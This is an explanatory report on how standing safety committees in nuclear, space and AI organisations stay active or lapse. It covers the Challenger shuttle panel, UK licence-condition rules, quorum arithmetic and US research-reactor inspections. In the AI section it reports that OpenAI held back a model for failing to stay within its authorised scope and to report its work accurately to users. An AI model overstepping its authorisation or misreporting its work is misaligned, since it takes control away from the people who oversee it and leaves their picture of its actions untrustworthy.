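# How Standing Safety Committees in Hazardous Industries and AI Companies Stay Active or Lapse

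## What a standing safety committee is and what it means for one to lapse

A standing safety committee meets repeatedly to watch over the safety of hazardous work and has no fixed end date, unlike a one-off inquiry, which reports and disbands. Nuclear operators, factories, space agencies and, more recently, AI developers have set up such committees. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has reviewed the dangers of nuclear reactors since 1953, and Congress wrote it into law in 1957. NASA's Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel began work in 1974, met 24 times by the end of 1978 and then faded out. It no longer existed when the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

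The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described the shuttle panel's history in its 1986 report. NASA had asked the panel to identify hazards to shuttle crews and to advise the programme's managers on dealing with them. Ten members came from the Johnson Space Center in Houston, and one each from the Dryden, Kennedy and Marshall centres and the Air Force. By the commission's account, the panel had "effectively ceased to exist" in 1980. The next year its original chairman retired, and NASA merged it with a subpanel that took over neither its members nor its functions. NASA had expected the panel to work through the shuttle's design, development and flight-test phases, but it stopped before the first of the four orbital test flights, in April 1981.

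### Regulators, licensees and release decisions

Many safety committees exist because someone outside the organisation can require them. A regulator is a public body with legal power over a hazardous activity. In the nuclear industry, it uses that power through licensing. Nobody may run a reactor without a licence, and the licence carries conditions. The organisation that holds the licence, called the licensee, answers to the regulator for the safety of its site. Britain's nuclear regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the American one is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to ONR's March 2026 guide for inspectors, most licence conditions set goals and leave the details to the licensee, because the licensee remains responsible for safety.

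American AI developers have no equivalent of a site licence. The nearest thing to permission to start up a reactor is the developer's own decision to release a new model, hold it back or add protections first. For example, under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the risk that remains after safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. In September 2026 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, fell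 short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work to users.

### The kinds of committee

A **licensee's nuclear safety committee** advises the company that runs a nuclear site. British site licences require one. The committee considers safety cases (written arguments that a plant, or a change to it, is safe), the plant modifications that matter most for safety, and the licensee's arrangements for meeting its licence. Its chair passes its advice to the board or senior managers, who make the decision. The committee may tell managers that a safety submission is inadequate and recommend that they reject it, but ONR does not want it to endorse or approve anything, since that would undermine its advisory role.

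ONR also thinks the committee should not do the checking itself. Nuclear companies have staff who do this continuously. *The UK Nuclear Industry Good Practice Guide to Independent Oversight* (Safety Directors Forum, 2024) describes departments that assess a site's performance from outside the operating line, report to directors, and should have authority to go anywhere and look at anything. A site could have a busy oversight department and a barely functioning committee, or the reverse, so the condition of one should not be taken as a sign of the condition of the other.

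A **joint worker and management committee** brings employees' representatives and managers together to review the measures that protect people at work and advise the employer. According to Health and Safety Executive (HSE) guidance, an employer in Britain must establish one within three months if at least two safety representatives ask for it in writing. Without such a request, that rule does not require the employer to form a committee.

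A **waste-minimisation committee** looks for ways to reduce the volume or hazard of radioactive or toxic waste at its source, and advises the managers of the site that produces it. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the country's nuclear weapons sites, has required waste-minimisation plans through a series of internal orders, and its Idaho office wrote one plan to satisfy three of them. The task force behind the DOE Nevada Operations Office's *Waste Minimization and Pollution Prevention Awareness Plan* (1994) did the work of such a committee for the Nevada Test Site. The name "task force" leaves some doubt about whether such a group is a standing committee. It is one only if it continues to track the waste and revise the plan after writing it.

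A **statutory advisory panel** is created by law and advises a public body. The standard American example is the reactor committee. It has at most 15 members and, according to NRC's *§ 1.13 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, reviews safety studies and applications to build and operate reactors. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* describes it as independent of the agency's staff, with the commissioners appointing its members and receiving its advice directly. Congress created a similar panel for NASA, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. It reports to both Congress and the head of NASA, according to the SpacePolicyOnline article *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III*.

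A **company board's safety committee** is a group of directors who review management's actual and proposed safety decisions. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, managers also present it with material changes to the framework itself. In November 2025 the committee had four members, led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an Associated Press profile published in The Independent, says the panel can halt a release. Kolter described its power more mildly, saying it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

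### Five outcomes

A committee is *active* if it meets as its charter requires, reviews what it is supposed to review and gets answers to its advice. It has *lapsed* if it has stopped meeting or doing its required work without anyone formally deciding to end it. A committee is dissolved when the organisation formally decides to *merge* it into another body or *abolish* it outright. A committee is *meeting without effect* if it still meets on schedule, but its advice changes nothing or it never hears about the dangers that matter.

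One committee can pass through several of these states. The shuttle panel was active until 1978, had lapsed by 1980 and was formally merged into a subpanel in 1981. The subpanel inherited neither its members nor its functions, so NASA had in effect abolished a body that was already defunct. The reactor committee was created by a merger in July 1953, when the Atomic Energy Commission combined two committees whose responsibilities had become entangled. It moved intact to the NRC when Congress created that agency in 1974, as the NRC recounts. Knowing that a committee merged is therefore of little use without knowing whether its successor took over the work.

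A committee can also be more or less active. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the reactor committee's staff and functions to the minimum its statute requires. A rule to carry out the order appeared on 17 November 2026 and takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), under the rule the NRC will no longer have to send the committee applications to renew reactor licences. The committee will also no longer review the agency's safety research every three years, and it will lose the right to propose that the commission begin writing a new rule and to receive a reply within 90 days.

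The NRC presents this change as a way to focus the committee's work. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) carries a statement in which NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the change directs the committee's expertise to "novel and safety-significant issues", and the committee's own chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed it. The rule also sets a minimum of seven members, where the statute set only a maximum, and the commission can still ask for any review it wants. But the committee loses a formal way to raise matters on its own initiative. This matters because part of its value is in noticing issues nobody has asked about. The 1957 law protects the committee's existence and core reviews much more than the rest of its work.

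### Measuring activity

Four measures cover most of what an outsider could hope to check: meetings held, meetings that reached a quorum (the minimum attendance for a meeting to be valid), required documents reviewed, and advice answered. These measures can differ widely for the same committee. Suppose a committee's charter calls for six meetings a year. It holds all six (100 per cent), but only four reach a quorum (67 per cent). It reviews eight of the 20 plant modifications that should have come before it (40 per cent), and managers reply to one of its five pieces of advice (20 per cent).

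The number of meetings a committee holds is the easiest figure to get and the most flattering, but a low count is informative even where a high one is not. In *Safety reps or safety committees*, the University and College Union, a British trade union, reported complaints of joint committee meetings "routinely cancelled and not re-arranged". Those committees existed on paper, but their calendars would have shown the problem. The union has an interest in such complaints and gave no figures, so its report shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

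A committee can stay active and still miss a serious hazard. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the shuttle continuously from 1971. After the first flight it looked into the external tank, landing gear, tyres, brakes, spare parts and the nozzles of the solid rocket boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no indication that the panel had ever examined the details of the booster joint, whose seals failed and destroyed *Challenger*. Judged by its number of meetings or topics, the panel would have seemed healthy. The commission did not blame it, reasoning that a body with such a broad remit could not uncover every problem, and concluded that a panel needs "a focused scope of responsibilities" to work well. The new limits on the reactor committee are also presented as a way to focus its work, but a narrower remit helps only if it includes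 the neglected hazard.

Checking whether an organization responded to a committee's advice comes closer to measuring the committee's effect, but it is still hard to show that the advice caused the response. In February 2026 the same NASA panel called the planned Artemis III Moon landing high risk. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reported that by October the landing had moved to the next mission, Artemis IV, and the panel was about to recommend that NASA re-examine that mission too. However, the unfinished lander and spacesuits that worried the panel were also putting pressure on NASA's schedule directly, so the order of events alone doesn't show whether the panel's warning caused the change.

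Reviews are easier to trace when documents carry dates. *Waste Minimization and Pollution Prevention* (2007), a chapter from SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, lists a check in April 2014 and a next thorough review due in April 2017. Readers can see whether the due date has passed, although an overdue date may mean only that an old copy is still in circulation.

Outsiders may have none of the four measures for a company board's committee. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his panel had ever halted or modified a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems publicly explained why, but the CBS News account does not mention the board's committee, which may have played a decisive role or only learned of the decision afterwards.

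ONR inspectors can read a nuclear committee's minutes and sit in on its meetings, but even so, ONR tells them that checking a licensee's compliance with the committee rule will not necessarily show how effective the committee is.

### Where the evidence comes from

A committee's charter, or terms of reference, sets out its task, powers, members and meeting rules. Charters are the easiest evidence to obtain, and for AI developers they make up much of what is public, but they show only what was intended. Inspection records are better evidence of practice, but they exist only where a regulator inspects, so the nuclear industry is better documented. Surveys cover the most committees, and have been used to count inactive ones among the local committees that plan for chemical accidents in the United States. Accident investigators get the most detail because they can question witnesses and obtain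 internal papers, but they investigate only after something has gone wrong.

Lapses are harder to document than abolitions. An organisation that abolishes a committee makes a decision on a particular date and usually announces it, whereas a committee that quietly stops meeting produces no more minutes, and its charter may stay unaltered in the files for years. Surveys will tend to undercount lapses because a committee with no chair or secretary has nobody to fill in a questionnaire. Accident reports have a different bias. Investigators don't examine committees that lapsed without a disaster or committees that prevented one, so a reader who relied only on accident reports would overestimate how often a lapse ends in catastrophe.

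The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought that the shuttle panel, had it survived, "might have identified" the kinds of problems behind the accident. That may be right, but the run of damaged seals in the booster's field joints did not begin until 1984, more than five years after the panel stopped meeting regularly, and the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, had only one seat on it. The case is solid evidence of how a committee gradually lapses, but much weaker evidence of what harm its absence did.

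Almost nobody would otherwise know about this case, either. The commission took the panel's dates from a history that the Johnson Space Center compiled on 16 April 1986, eleven weeks after the accident. The commissioners had been alerted to the state of NASA's safety organisation when they realised, after many hours of testimony, that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

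## The charter: members, quorum and independence

A British nuclear company cannot set or change its safety committee's charter on its own. Licence Condition 13, one of 36 standard conditions attached to nuclear site licences, requires the company to have a committee, and paragraphs 2 to 7 govern the committee's terms of reference, its members and the validity of its meetings. The condition's wording is nearly identical in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) and ONR's 2026 guide for inspectors, although ONR revised the guide several times in between.

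### Paragraphs 2 to 7

Under paragraph 2, the company must send the terms of reference to ONR, and it may not form the committee until ONR approves them. Under paragraph 3, the company may not alter the terms later without ONR's approval. ONR describes approved terms as "frozen", but Condition 1 of the licence lets ONR modify or withdraw any approval it has given.

Paragraph 4 requires the committee to have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. At least five members, again including an independent one, must attend each meeting. Under paragraph 6, the members' combined qualifications, posts and experience must enable the committee to consider anything likely to come before it and to advise on it with authority. A committee of seven excellent reactor physicists could therefore satisfy paragraph 4 but fail paragraph 6 at a site whose main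 problem was ageing waste silos.

Under paragraph 5, ONR can reject a committee member after the company appoints them. The company immediately sends ONR the person's name, qualifications, current posts and relevant experience. If ONR notifies the company that it does not agree to the appointment, the person cannot stay on the committee. The paragraph applies only to appointments, so it does not let ONR stop the company from removing a member.

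Paragraph 7 allows the committee to consider matters or give advice only in a properly constituted meeting. Four members are too few for one, so their discussion does not count as the committee's advice. The only exception is an arrangement, separately approved by ONR, for urgent safety proposals. ONR's guide limits this arrangement to real safety urgency, so a company that merely wants an answer before a commercial deadline has to wait for a valid meeting.

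### The test of independence

The licence does not define "independent", but under ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* members are not independent if they benefit, or are likely to benefit, from the licensee in any way other than through their committee fees. This rules out employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Retired staff with no executive role may serve as independent members, but not as the only one. People whose employer does work for the licensee qualify only if effective internal barriers separate them from that work. If the licensee belongs to a larger group, someone from a sister company can qualify, but ONR then expects a balance of members that keeps the committee genuinely independent.

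This test mainly covers financial ties, which an inspector can check against a CV and a list of contracts. It is less good at detecting loyalty. Someone who spent 30 years in the same small industry as the managers may share their assumptions without being paid by them, and the rule about retired staff only partly addresses this. The company also still controls the fee, because it makes the appointments.

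That hold was a little easier to see at Hinkley Point C, the power station under construction in Somerset. ONR's *Approvals of (i) Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2024) explains that the company introduced a fixed appointment period for independent members, after which the committee's chair may offer an extension if the member agrees. ONR expected no substantive effect on the committee's work. A fixed period brings in new people and prompts a regular review, but it also gives the company a routine chance to part with an awkward member without a dismissal. The committee commented that the company should take care not to change all its independent members at once.

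ONR accepts that a company may still fill most of the seats with its own employees, but asks for internal members who feel able to challenge their colleagues despite depending on the company for their jobs. An internal member who cannot attend may send a qualified deputy if the chair agrees in advance, but the deputy should not count towards the quorum. If deputies counted, a company could hold valid meetings with stand-ins about whom paragraph 5 does not require it to tell ONR anything. Inspectors also look at how often deputies attend.

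### Sizewell C: from shadow committee to approval

The company behind Sizewell C, a power station on the Suffolk coast, had a safety committee well before its licence required one. According to ONR's *Approval of Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2025), a preliminary committee met several times, for the last time in March 2017. No licence obliged the company to continue, and it held no more meetings for over two years. In mid-2019, expecting to apply for a licence, the company set up a "shadow" committee, which took its terms of reference and most of its members from Hinkley Point C. It met when needed, straight after the Hinkley committee.

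The company applied for its licence in June 2020. That month ONR staff watched part of the shadow committee's third meeting and found it well chaired, with members who had read the papers and asked searching questions. In early 2022 ONR inspected the draft arrangements and interviewed several members, including the outgoing and incoming chairs. ONR did not examine the committee again when it reassessed the application in 2023 and 2024, but it kept reading the minutes.

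The licence came into force on 7 May 2024, and the company asked for approval of the committee's terms the next day. It enclosed the terms, the proposed members' CVs and a work instruction, which explains in more detail how to run the committee. ONR compared the new terms with the shadow committee's and with those already in force at Hinkley. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a new company name and some reordered sections.

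ONR looked more closely at two new clauses that came from an agreement between the project's shareholders. One let directors appointed by the shareholders receive the committee's papers and attend as observers. The other barred the committee from deciding "Reserved Matters", a category defined in the agreement. This could in principle have put a safety question out of the committee's reach. ONR had already examined the agreement and was satisfied that the reserved matters were commercial and financial and that shareholders would not decide questions of nuclear safety. It accepted both clauses.

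The licence requires seven members, one of them independent, and the company proposed ten, five of them independent. All ten already sat on the shadow committee, and several also sat on Hinkley's. ONR saw no reason to object to any of them. Its assessors recommended that a director of regulation sign Licence Instrument 500, which would formally approve the terms. ONR published the assessment in February 2025, but the assessors probably did most of the work within weeks of the request, because they compared the terms with a Hinkley version that ONR approved in 2018 and replaced in May 2024.

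ONR's approval of any arrangements for urgent proposals had to wait, because the licence requires the committee to consider them first and the committee did not legally exist until ONR approved its terms. The company planned to take the arrangements to the first meeting under the licence and then apply again.

ONR checked most thoroughly who the members were and whether anything might restrict what they could discuss. It would have been less likely to notice a flaw common to both sites, because it concentrated on how one set of terms differed from another it had already approved.

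ONR's *Approval under licence Condition 13(2)* (2012) contains the first Hinkley instrument, which was signed on 27 November 2012 and took effect on 3 December. It approves only version 4.0 of the terms, dated 19 October 2012, and the company needed another instrument to adopt version 5.0. That instrument, in ONR's *Approval under Licence Condition 13(3)* (2013), replaces the old version with the new one and withdraws the earlier approval, so only one version is in force at a time.

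### The arithmetic of a quorum

Approved terms are of little use if too few members attend. Suppose a committee has the legal minimum of seven members, each attends 80 per cent of meetings, and one member's absence does not make another's more or less likely.

Suppose only one of the seven members is independent. A meeting is then valid only if that person comes (probability 0.8) and at least four of the other six come (probability about 0.90). The probability of both is about 0.72, so more than a quarter of meetings would be invalid even though each member attends 80% of the time.

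Now suppose two of the seven are independent. The chance that at least five members come is about 0.85. This includes the cases in which only the five internal members come, which have a probability of 0.8⁵ × 0.2², or about 0.01. Subtracting them leaves 0.84. Raising each figure to the fourth power gives the chance that all four quarterly meetings are valid.

| Members | Independent members | One meeting valid | Four in a row valid |
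|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 72% | 27% |
| 7 | 2 | 84% | 50% |
| 7 | 3 | 85% | 53% |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 97% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding a second independent member. With three, any five people present must include at least one of them, so the independence rule no longer prevents any meetings, and only a larger committee would help much more. The last row uses Sizewell C's numbers with the licence's minimum quorum of five. Because the quorum is a fixed number rather than a share of the members, each extra member makes it easier to reach.

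On these assumptions, if deputies counted towards the quorum and every absent manager sent one, the share of valid meetings would rise from 72 to 80 per cent for a committee with one independent member, and from 84 to 96 per cent for a committee with two. By not counting deputies, ONR in effect accepts fewer valid meetings to make sure that the quorum consists of appointed members.

Vacancies do more damage. If one of six internal members leaves and nobody replaces them, the chance of a valid meeting falls from 72 to 59 per cent, and the company also breaches the seven-member minimum. If the only independent member leaves, the committee cannot hold a valid meeting until the company appoints another. The Hinkley committee's advice about staggering replacements therefore looks sensible, but a company cannot stagger the replacement of independent members if it has only one.

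Real attendance is unlikely to follow the model closely. Attendance will be better than these figures if the secretary checks diaries before fixing a date. But absences can cluster, for example when a plant problem keeps several managers away on the same day, and that may be when the committee has most to discuss.

The number of meetings also matters. Urenco UK, which enriches uranium, told ONR in 2021 that its committee would meet monthly instead of quarterly (ONR, *Assessment of the revised Terms of Reference of the Urenco UK Limited*, 2021). If each meeting had a 72 per cent chance of being valid, a committee meeting monthly would have only about a 2 per cent chance of holding all twelve meetings validly. But it would average between eight and nine valid meetings a year, against about three on a quarterly schedule. A failed meeting would also delay business by one month instead of three.

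### Who can change the rules

Licence Condition 13 sets no meeting frequency, so the company has to set one in its own documents. A commitment to meet monthly is much more binding in the committee's terms of reference, which the company cannot change without ONR's approval, than in a work instruction or similar procedure. ONR does not approve procedures, and the company may change them without telling ONR as long as they do not contradict the approved terms. Urenco submitted its new meeting frequency to ONR along with its revised terms, a longer period for members to read papers and a yearly review of their competence.

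Until 2024, a work instruction at Hinkley Point C defined which of the committee's comments counted as formal advice. The company then moved the definition into the terms of reference, so it could no longer change the definition alone. ONR called the move helpful.

The committee was a weaker check on the same amendment than ONR was. The company sent it the changes "for information", so members did not have to deliberate on them. One member questioned this, and ONR's assessor would ordinarily have expected the company to ask for the committee's advice, but everyone then agreed that the changes were too small for it to matter. Paragraph 3 requires ONR's approval but not the committee's.

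One drawback of freezing the text is that even trivial edits need approval. In September 2025 the Hinkley company asked to replace the title "Safety & Regulation Director" with "Safety & Schedule Assurance Director", to adopt ONR's latest term for the committee's advice and to tidy some wording. ONR's *Approvals of (i) Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2026), published the following June, found all these changes minor. The assessor also noticed that the new text still called the chief executive the managing director, and that an asterisk now pointed to a deleted footnote. The chief executive's title will need correcting in a later version, which will also need approval. This burden gives companies a reason to keep their terms short and put the detail elsewhere. However, the requirement also means that somebody outside the company reads every change, and a company that wanted to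 remove its independent members from the quorum would need the same approval.

The nearest American equivalents to a British nuclear safety committee are the review committees that utilities run. The rules for these committees used to be in each plant's technical specifications, which are part of the operating licence, so a utility could change the rules only if the NRC approved a licence amendment. Utilities kept asking for amendments because the specifications described their organisations in detail and the organisations kept changing.

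NRC's *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* (1995), a letter to all reactor licensees, confirmed that utilities could choose to move their "review and audit" requirements into the quality assurance plan, the company's programme for controlling the quality of safety-related work. A utility could copy the old text unchanged, or describe its review organisations and cite an industry standard that already contained the same provisions. Once they had moved the rules, utilities could also do many audits less often, depending on how well each part of the plant was performing, with at most two years between audits. Some audits kept their fixed intervals, including a fire protection audit by outside consultants every three years.

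Under the rule in force in 1995, a utility still needed the NRC's approval before reducing a commitment in its quality assurance plan. It could add a member or a meeting without asking, but not drop one. But the protection was weaker than before the move. Every change to the text had previously gone to the NRC, whereas now the utility made the first judgement about whether a change was a reduction.

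The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had petitioned the NRC to let utilities make a wider range of changes to their plans without prior approval, arguing that the existing rule took no account of whether a change mattered for safety. Its proposal excluded changes that involved the technical specifications, but that exclusion would no longer have protected a committee rule that had already moved out of them. Each step alone was a modest saving of paperwork, but together they could have moved a committee's rules out of the licence and into the utility's control. The staff were still considering the petition when they sent the letter.

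Regulators dropped some of their rules for hospital committees outright. Many hospitals that treated patients with radioactive material had to have a radiation safety committee, and NRC rules prescribed how often it met, its quorum, its records and its membership. In 1998 the NRC proposed to drop the requirement for a committee, as part of a plan to concentrate on the riskiest procedures and give licensees more choice of method. NRC's *Medical Use of Byproduct Material* (2002) reports that most of those who commented on the point wanted to keep the committee. They argued that it brought together expertise from across the hospital and gave the radiation safety officer support and access to management, and that it was wrong to assume other hospital committees would cover the subject. Opponents replied that there was no evidence that doing without a committee endangered anyone. One commenter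 suggested keeping the committee but cutting the detailed rules about how it worked.

Under the final rule, which took effect in October 2002, only licensees that provided two or more types of higher-risk treatment had to have a safety committee, though the requirement now covered free-standing clinics as well as hospitals. The NRC kept a list of required members but deleted the rules on how often the committee met, what its minutes contained and which tasks it performed. It also made management, rather than the committee, responsible for approving the physicians, pharmacists and certain physicists who worked with the radioactive material. The agency expected many licensees to keep a committee even where they no longer had to.

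The rule in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, still requires the committee to include an authorised user for each type of treatment, the radiation safety officer, a nursing representative and a manager who is neither an authorised user nor the safety officer. The committee need not include anyone from outside the hospital, and the rule sets no quorum or meeting interval.

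A hospital can add quarterly meetings to its own procedures and later remove them. The federal rule allows many changes to a hospital's radiation protection programme as long as the safety officer and management approve them, they comply with the regulations and the licence, and the hospital instructs the affected staff. A hospital whose committee last met two years ago has not missed any meeting date set by the federal rule. An inspector who objected would have to argue that the committee had stopped overseeing the use of radioactive material, which is harder to prove than a missed meeting.

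## Required referrals, minutes and inspection

Licence Condition 13 sets no meeting dates for British nuclear safety committees, but paragraph 1 requires the company to refer certain matters to its committee, which can consider them only at a valid meeting. On a site where engineers keep altering the plant, referrals are frequent, so a company that let its committee lapse would soon have to delay projects or break its licence. The first people to complain would probably be project managers waiting for advice, who may otherwise have no interest in the committee.

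### One modification, from referral to reply

Suppose a company wants to replace the pumps that cool a spent fuel pond. Condition 22 of the licence covers modifications to existing plant, and ONR expects the company's arrangements under that condition to require that the proposals that matter most for safety go to the committee. Once the arrangements require this, referral is a duty under paragraph 1(a) of Condition 13, which covers everything that must go to the committee "by or under" the licence conditions.

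The pump proposal could also have reached the committee by other routes. Under paragraphs 1(b) and 1(c), ONR can specify particular documents, such as the site's emergency plan, or any matter that affects safety on or off the site, such as a decommissioning programme. Paragraph 1(d) lets the company add whatever else it thinks the committee should see. ONR expects companies to list enough in the committee's terms of reference that it rarely needs to use these powers.

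The weak point in the referral process is the first step, when someone in the company grades a proposal, such as a pump replacement, for safety significance. If the grade is too low, the committee may never see the proposal. ONR partly addresses this by saying that the company should also submit a schedule of forthcoming business to the committee for advice. Members can then ask why a large project is missing from the schedule, but they are much less likely to notice a small modification that someone graded wrongly.

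The schedule also separates papers for advice from papers for information, on which the committee gives no advice. The company at Hinkley Point C sent its committee the changes to the committee's own terms as a paper for information. ONR wants companies to review periodically how they choose between the two labels.

At the meeting, the project's engineers present their paper and members question them. Suppose the committee advises the company to keep the old pumps in place until the new ones have run for a month. Under paragraph 8, the company must send ONR a full and accurate record of the discussion, including this advice, within 14 days of the meeting. Paragraph 9 also lets ONR demand copies of the papers.

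A regulator used to receiving minutes every month or quarter can more easily spot a lapse when none arrive. The 14-day limit is not enough on its own, because it runs from the date of a meeting, and a company that holds no meetings never misses it. ONR also has to know how often the committee should meet, which is one more reason to put the frequency in the approved terms of reference.

The committee's chair then passes the advice on the pumps to the board or senior managers. If they decide that running the new pumps for two weeks is enough, they have rejected the advice in part, and paragraph 10 requires the company to tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. The duty begins when the company intends to reject the advice, so ONR may have time to object before anyone removes the old pumps. ONR also expects the managers to record their reasons in the minutes of their own meeting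 and share them with the chair, who should tell the members. The site's annual review should include a summary of the committee's advice and what the company did about it.

Under paragraph 10, the company has to tell ONR only when it rejects advice, and ONR counts a comment as advice only if ignoring it could significantly harm nuclear safety or break a licence condition. Members who think the month of running matters should therefore make sure the minutes record their comment on it as advice. The paragraph also doesn't cover delay, so a company that neither accepts nor rejects the advice has no rejection to report, although ONR expects it to have a process for answering the chair.

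### The urgent route

Suppose one of the old pumps fails on a Saturday and the company wants to install a temporary replacement that night. Gathering five members, one of them independent, could take days. Paragraph 11 makes an exception for urgent safety proposals, which lets the company get advice without a full meeting. Companies don't have to make arrangements for using this exception, but without them they can't get the committee's advice between valid meetings.

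ONR expects the company to consult as many members as practicable, including an independent one where possible, and to tell ONR as soon as it can. The proposal must still go to a proper meeting at the earliest opportunity. By then the temporary pump may have been running for weeks, so the committee can advise the company to remove it but can no longer advise against installing it.

The urgent procedure could become a way round the committee. Paragraph 11 sets no minimum number of members, so loosely written arrangements might let a company rely on two or three employees it could reach by phone. The temptation would be greatest when a project is late, since managers can easily mistake a commercial deadline for an emergency. According to ONR's guide, the event behind a genuine urgent proposal is likely to be one that the company must also handle under Condition 7, which covers incidents on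 the site. A failed cooling pump would probably qualify, but a crane hire ending on Friday would not. An inspector could therefore compare the list of urgent proposals with the list of incidents and ask about any proposal without a matching incident.

Paragraph 12 also bars the company from changing the urgent arrangements, which let it bypass the committee, unless the committee has considered the change and ONR has approved it. The committee has no such right over changes to its own terms of reference.

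### What inspectors found at American research reactors

American research reactors provide a public record of referrals that went wrong. These are small reactors that universities, companies and government laboratories use for teaching and experiments. Their licences commonly require a review committee, and inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) check its work. The NRC grades violations from Severity Level I, the most serious, to Level IV, and records some less serious ones without formally citing them.

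In January 2022, staff at the University of Texas at Austin loaded ten fuel elements into the reactor, including two clad in aluminium, although the licence allowed only stainless steel. The reactor ran with the wrong fuel until 17 October, when a new acting manager discovered the mistake while updating the records. In *14-Day Report*, the laboratory's account to the NRC, Charlton, Whaley and Terry (2022) calculated that the fuel had stayed below 500°C, the limit the NRC has accepted for this type of aluminium-clad fuel, and found no damage.

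A committee could hardly have reviewed that change, because the staff did not know they were making it. The investigation also found a deliberate change. The laboratory has to measure its fuel elements regularly for stretching, which can lead to cladding failure. In 2018 staff tested an underwater camera and scale to replace an unreliable strain gauge, and they used the camera for the 2020 and 2022 inspections without revising the written procedure. They also skipped the evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59, the federal rule that specifies which changes a reactor operator may make without the NRC's prior approval.

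Charlton and colleagues thought at first that the new method would probably have passed that evaluation without needing the NRC's approval. But according to *Unlicensed/Aluminum Fuel Event at The University of Texas* (Whaley, 2023), a presentation by the laboratory's associate director, staff realised while re-inspecting the fuel that they had been comparing each element with a standard length instead of its own original length, so the method could not measure stretching.

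It is uncertain whether the committee would have caught this in 2018. Staff tracked down the original lengths while the committee was reviewing a revised procedure in October 2022, which suggests that outside questions helped. But they didn't understand why those lengths mattered until later, with the fuel in front of them.

The NRC's special inspection found that the laboratory had made changes without the committee's review. Whaley traces part of the problem to 2010, when the committee approved a revised procedure that did not mention the federal rule. The reactor manager at the time believed the rule did not apply to procedures. After discussions with the laboratory's director and the NRC, the manager received a form for applying the rule, but the version in the laboratory's administrative procedure lacked some of the form's questions and had no instructions. By 2022, inspectors were finding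 forms marked "50.59 not required" on which someone had still answered the questions that determine whether it is required.

The committee had not lapsed, but the changes had never reached it. It received a summary of the event the day after the discovery, and some members met staff twice to discuss the repairs and what the laboratory had to report. It took about ten days to review and approve the new inspection procedure, then approved the corrective actions for restarting the reactor, which ran again on 1 December.

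NRC's *University of Texas at Austin*, a notice sent in May 2023, put the use of the wrong fuel at Severity Level III. The agency imposed no fine, citing the laboratory's corrective actions and clean recent record. TRTR (2026), an association of research-reactor operators that keeps a list of NRC inspections, puts the separate committee failure at Level IV. However, NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023) counted only one apparent violation and one minor one from the special inspection, with no Level IV. Level IV is more likely, because TRTR's list describes the committee failure specifically.

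To correct the problem, the laboratory trained its staff and began writing proper instructions for applying the federal rule. It also added a management check on changes to the core, which addresses the fuel mistake more directly than it addresses the missing reviews. In January 2024 an inspector confirmed that the corrective actions for the fuel violation were in place and closed the violation, according to NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Inspection Report No. 05000602/2024201* (2024).

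The operators' lists cover roughly 260 inspections between January 2020 and June 2026. Five of those inspections produced findings about a committee's meetings, reviews or audits.

| Reactor | Inspection | Finding | Severity | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho State | June 2020 | Staff did not correct faults from an audit within 15 months | One Level IV and one non-cited, for two failings | Follow-up missing from the list |
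| Walthousen, New York | October 2021 | Review board did not meet as often as required | Level IV | No violations at the September 2023 safety inspection |
| University of Texas | November 2022 | Committee did not review changes | Level IV | Training; new instructions in draft by June 2023 |
| Texas A&M | December 2024 | University did not carry out audits as often as required | One Level IV and three non-cited, for four failings | Follow-up on file; NRC later updated the violation |
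| Purdue | April 2026 | Staff ran an experiment under a procedure the committee had not approved | Level IV | Follow-up still "Awaiting" |

As in the Austin case, work at Purdue went ahead without the committee, and nothing in the entry suggests that the committee had stopped meeting. TRTR still marked the follow-up as awaited in a list that runs to late June 2026, so the list includes no correction.

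Texas A&M's Reactor Safety Board advises two directors on reactor safety, according to Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station's *2022 Annual Report*. The university's case looks different because its audit failing was probably one symptom of a site falling behind on its routine duties. The December 2024 findings also included late annual reports, late follow-up reports on incidents and late calibration of radiation monitors. Inspectors who visited another reactor at the university at the same time found late annual reports there too. TRTR does not say which of the four failings received the Level IV, or what the university did to correct the audit failing.

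Only the Walthousen entry, in TRTR's list for 2019 to 2022, records missed meetings. The same inspection found that Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, which runs the reactor, had not done required tests on an air monitor. The entry gives no reason for the missed meetings, though the pandemic is an obvious possibility. The NRC cited Rensselaer, but in 2020 it had declined to cite the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a safety check that the pandemic delayed.

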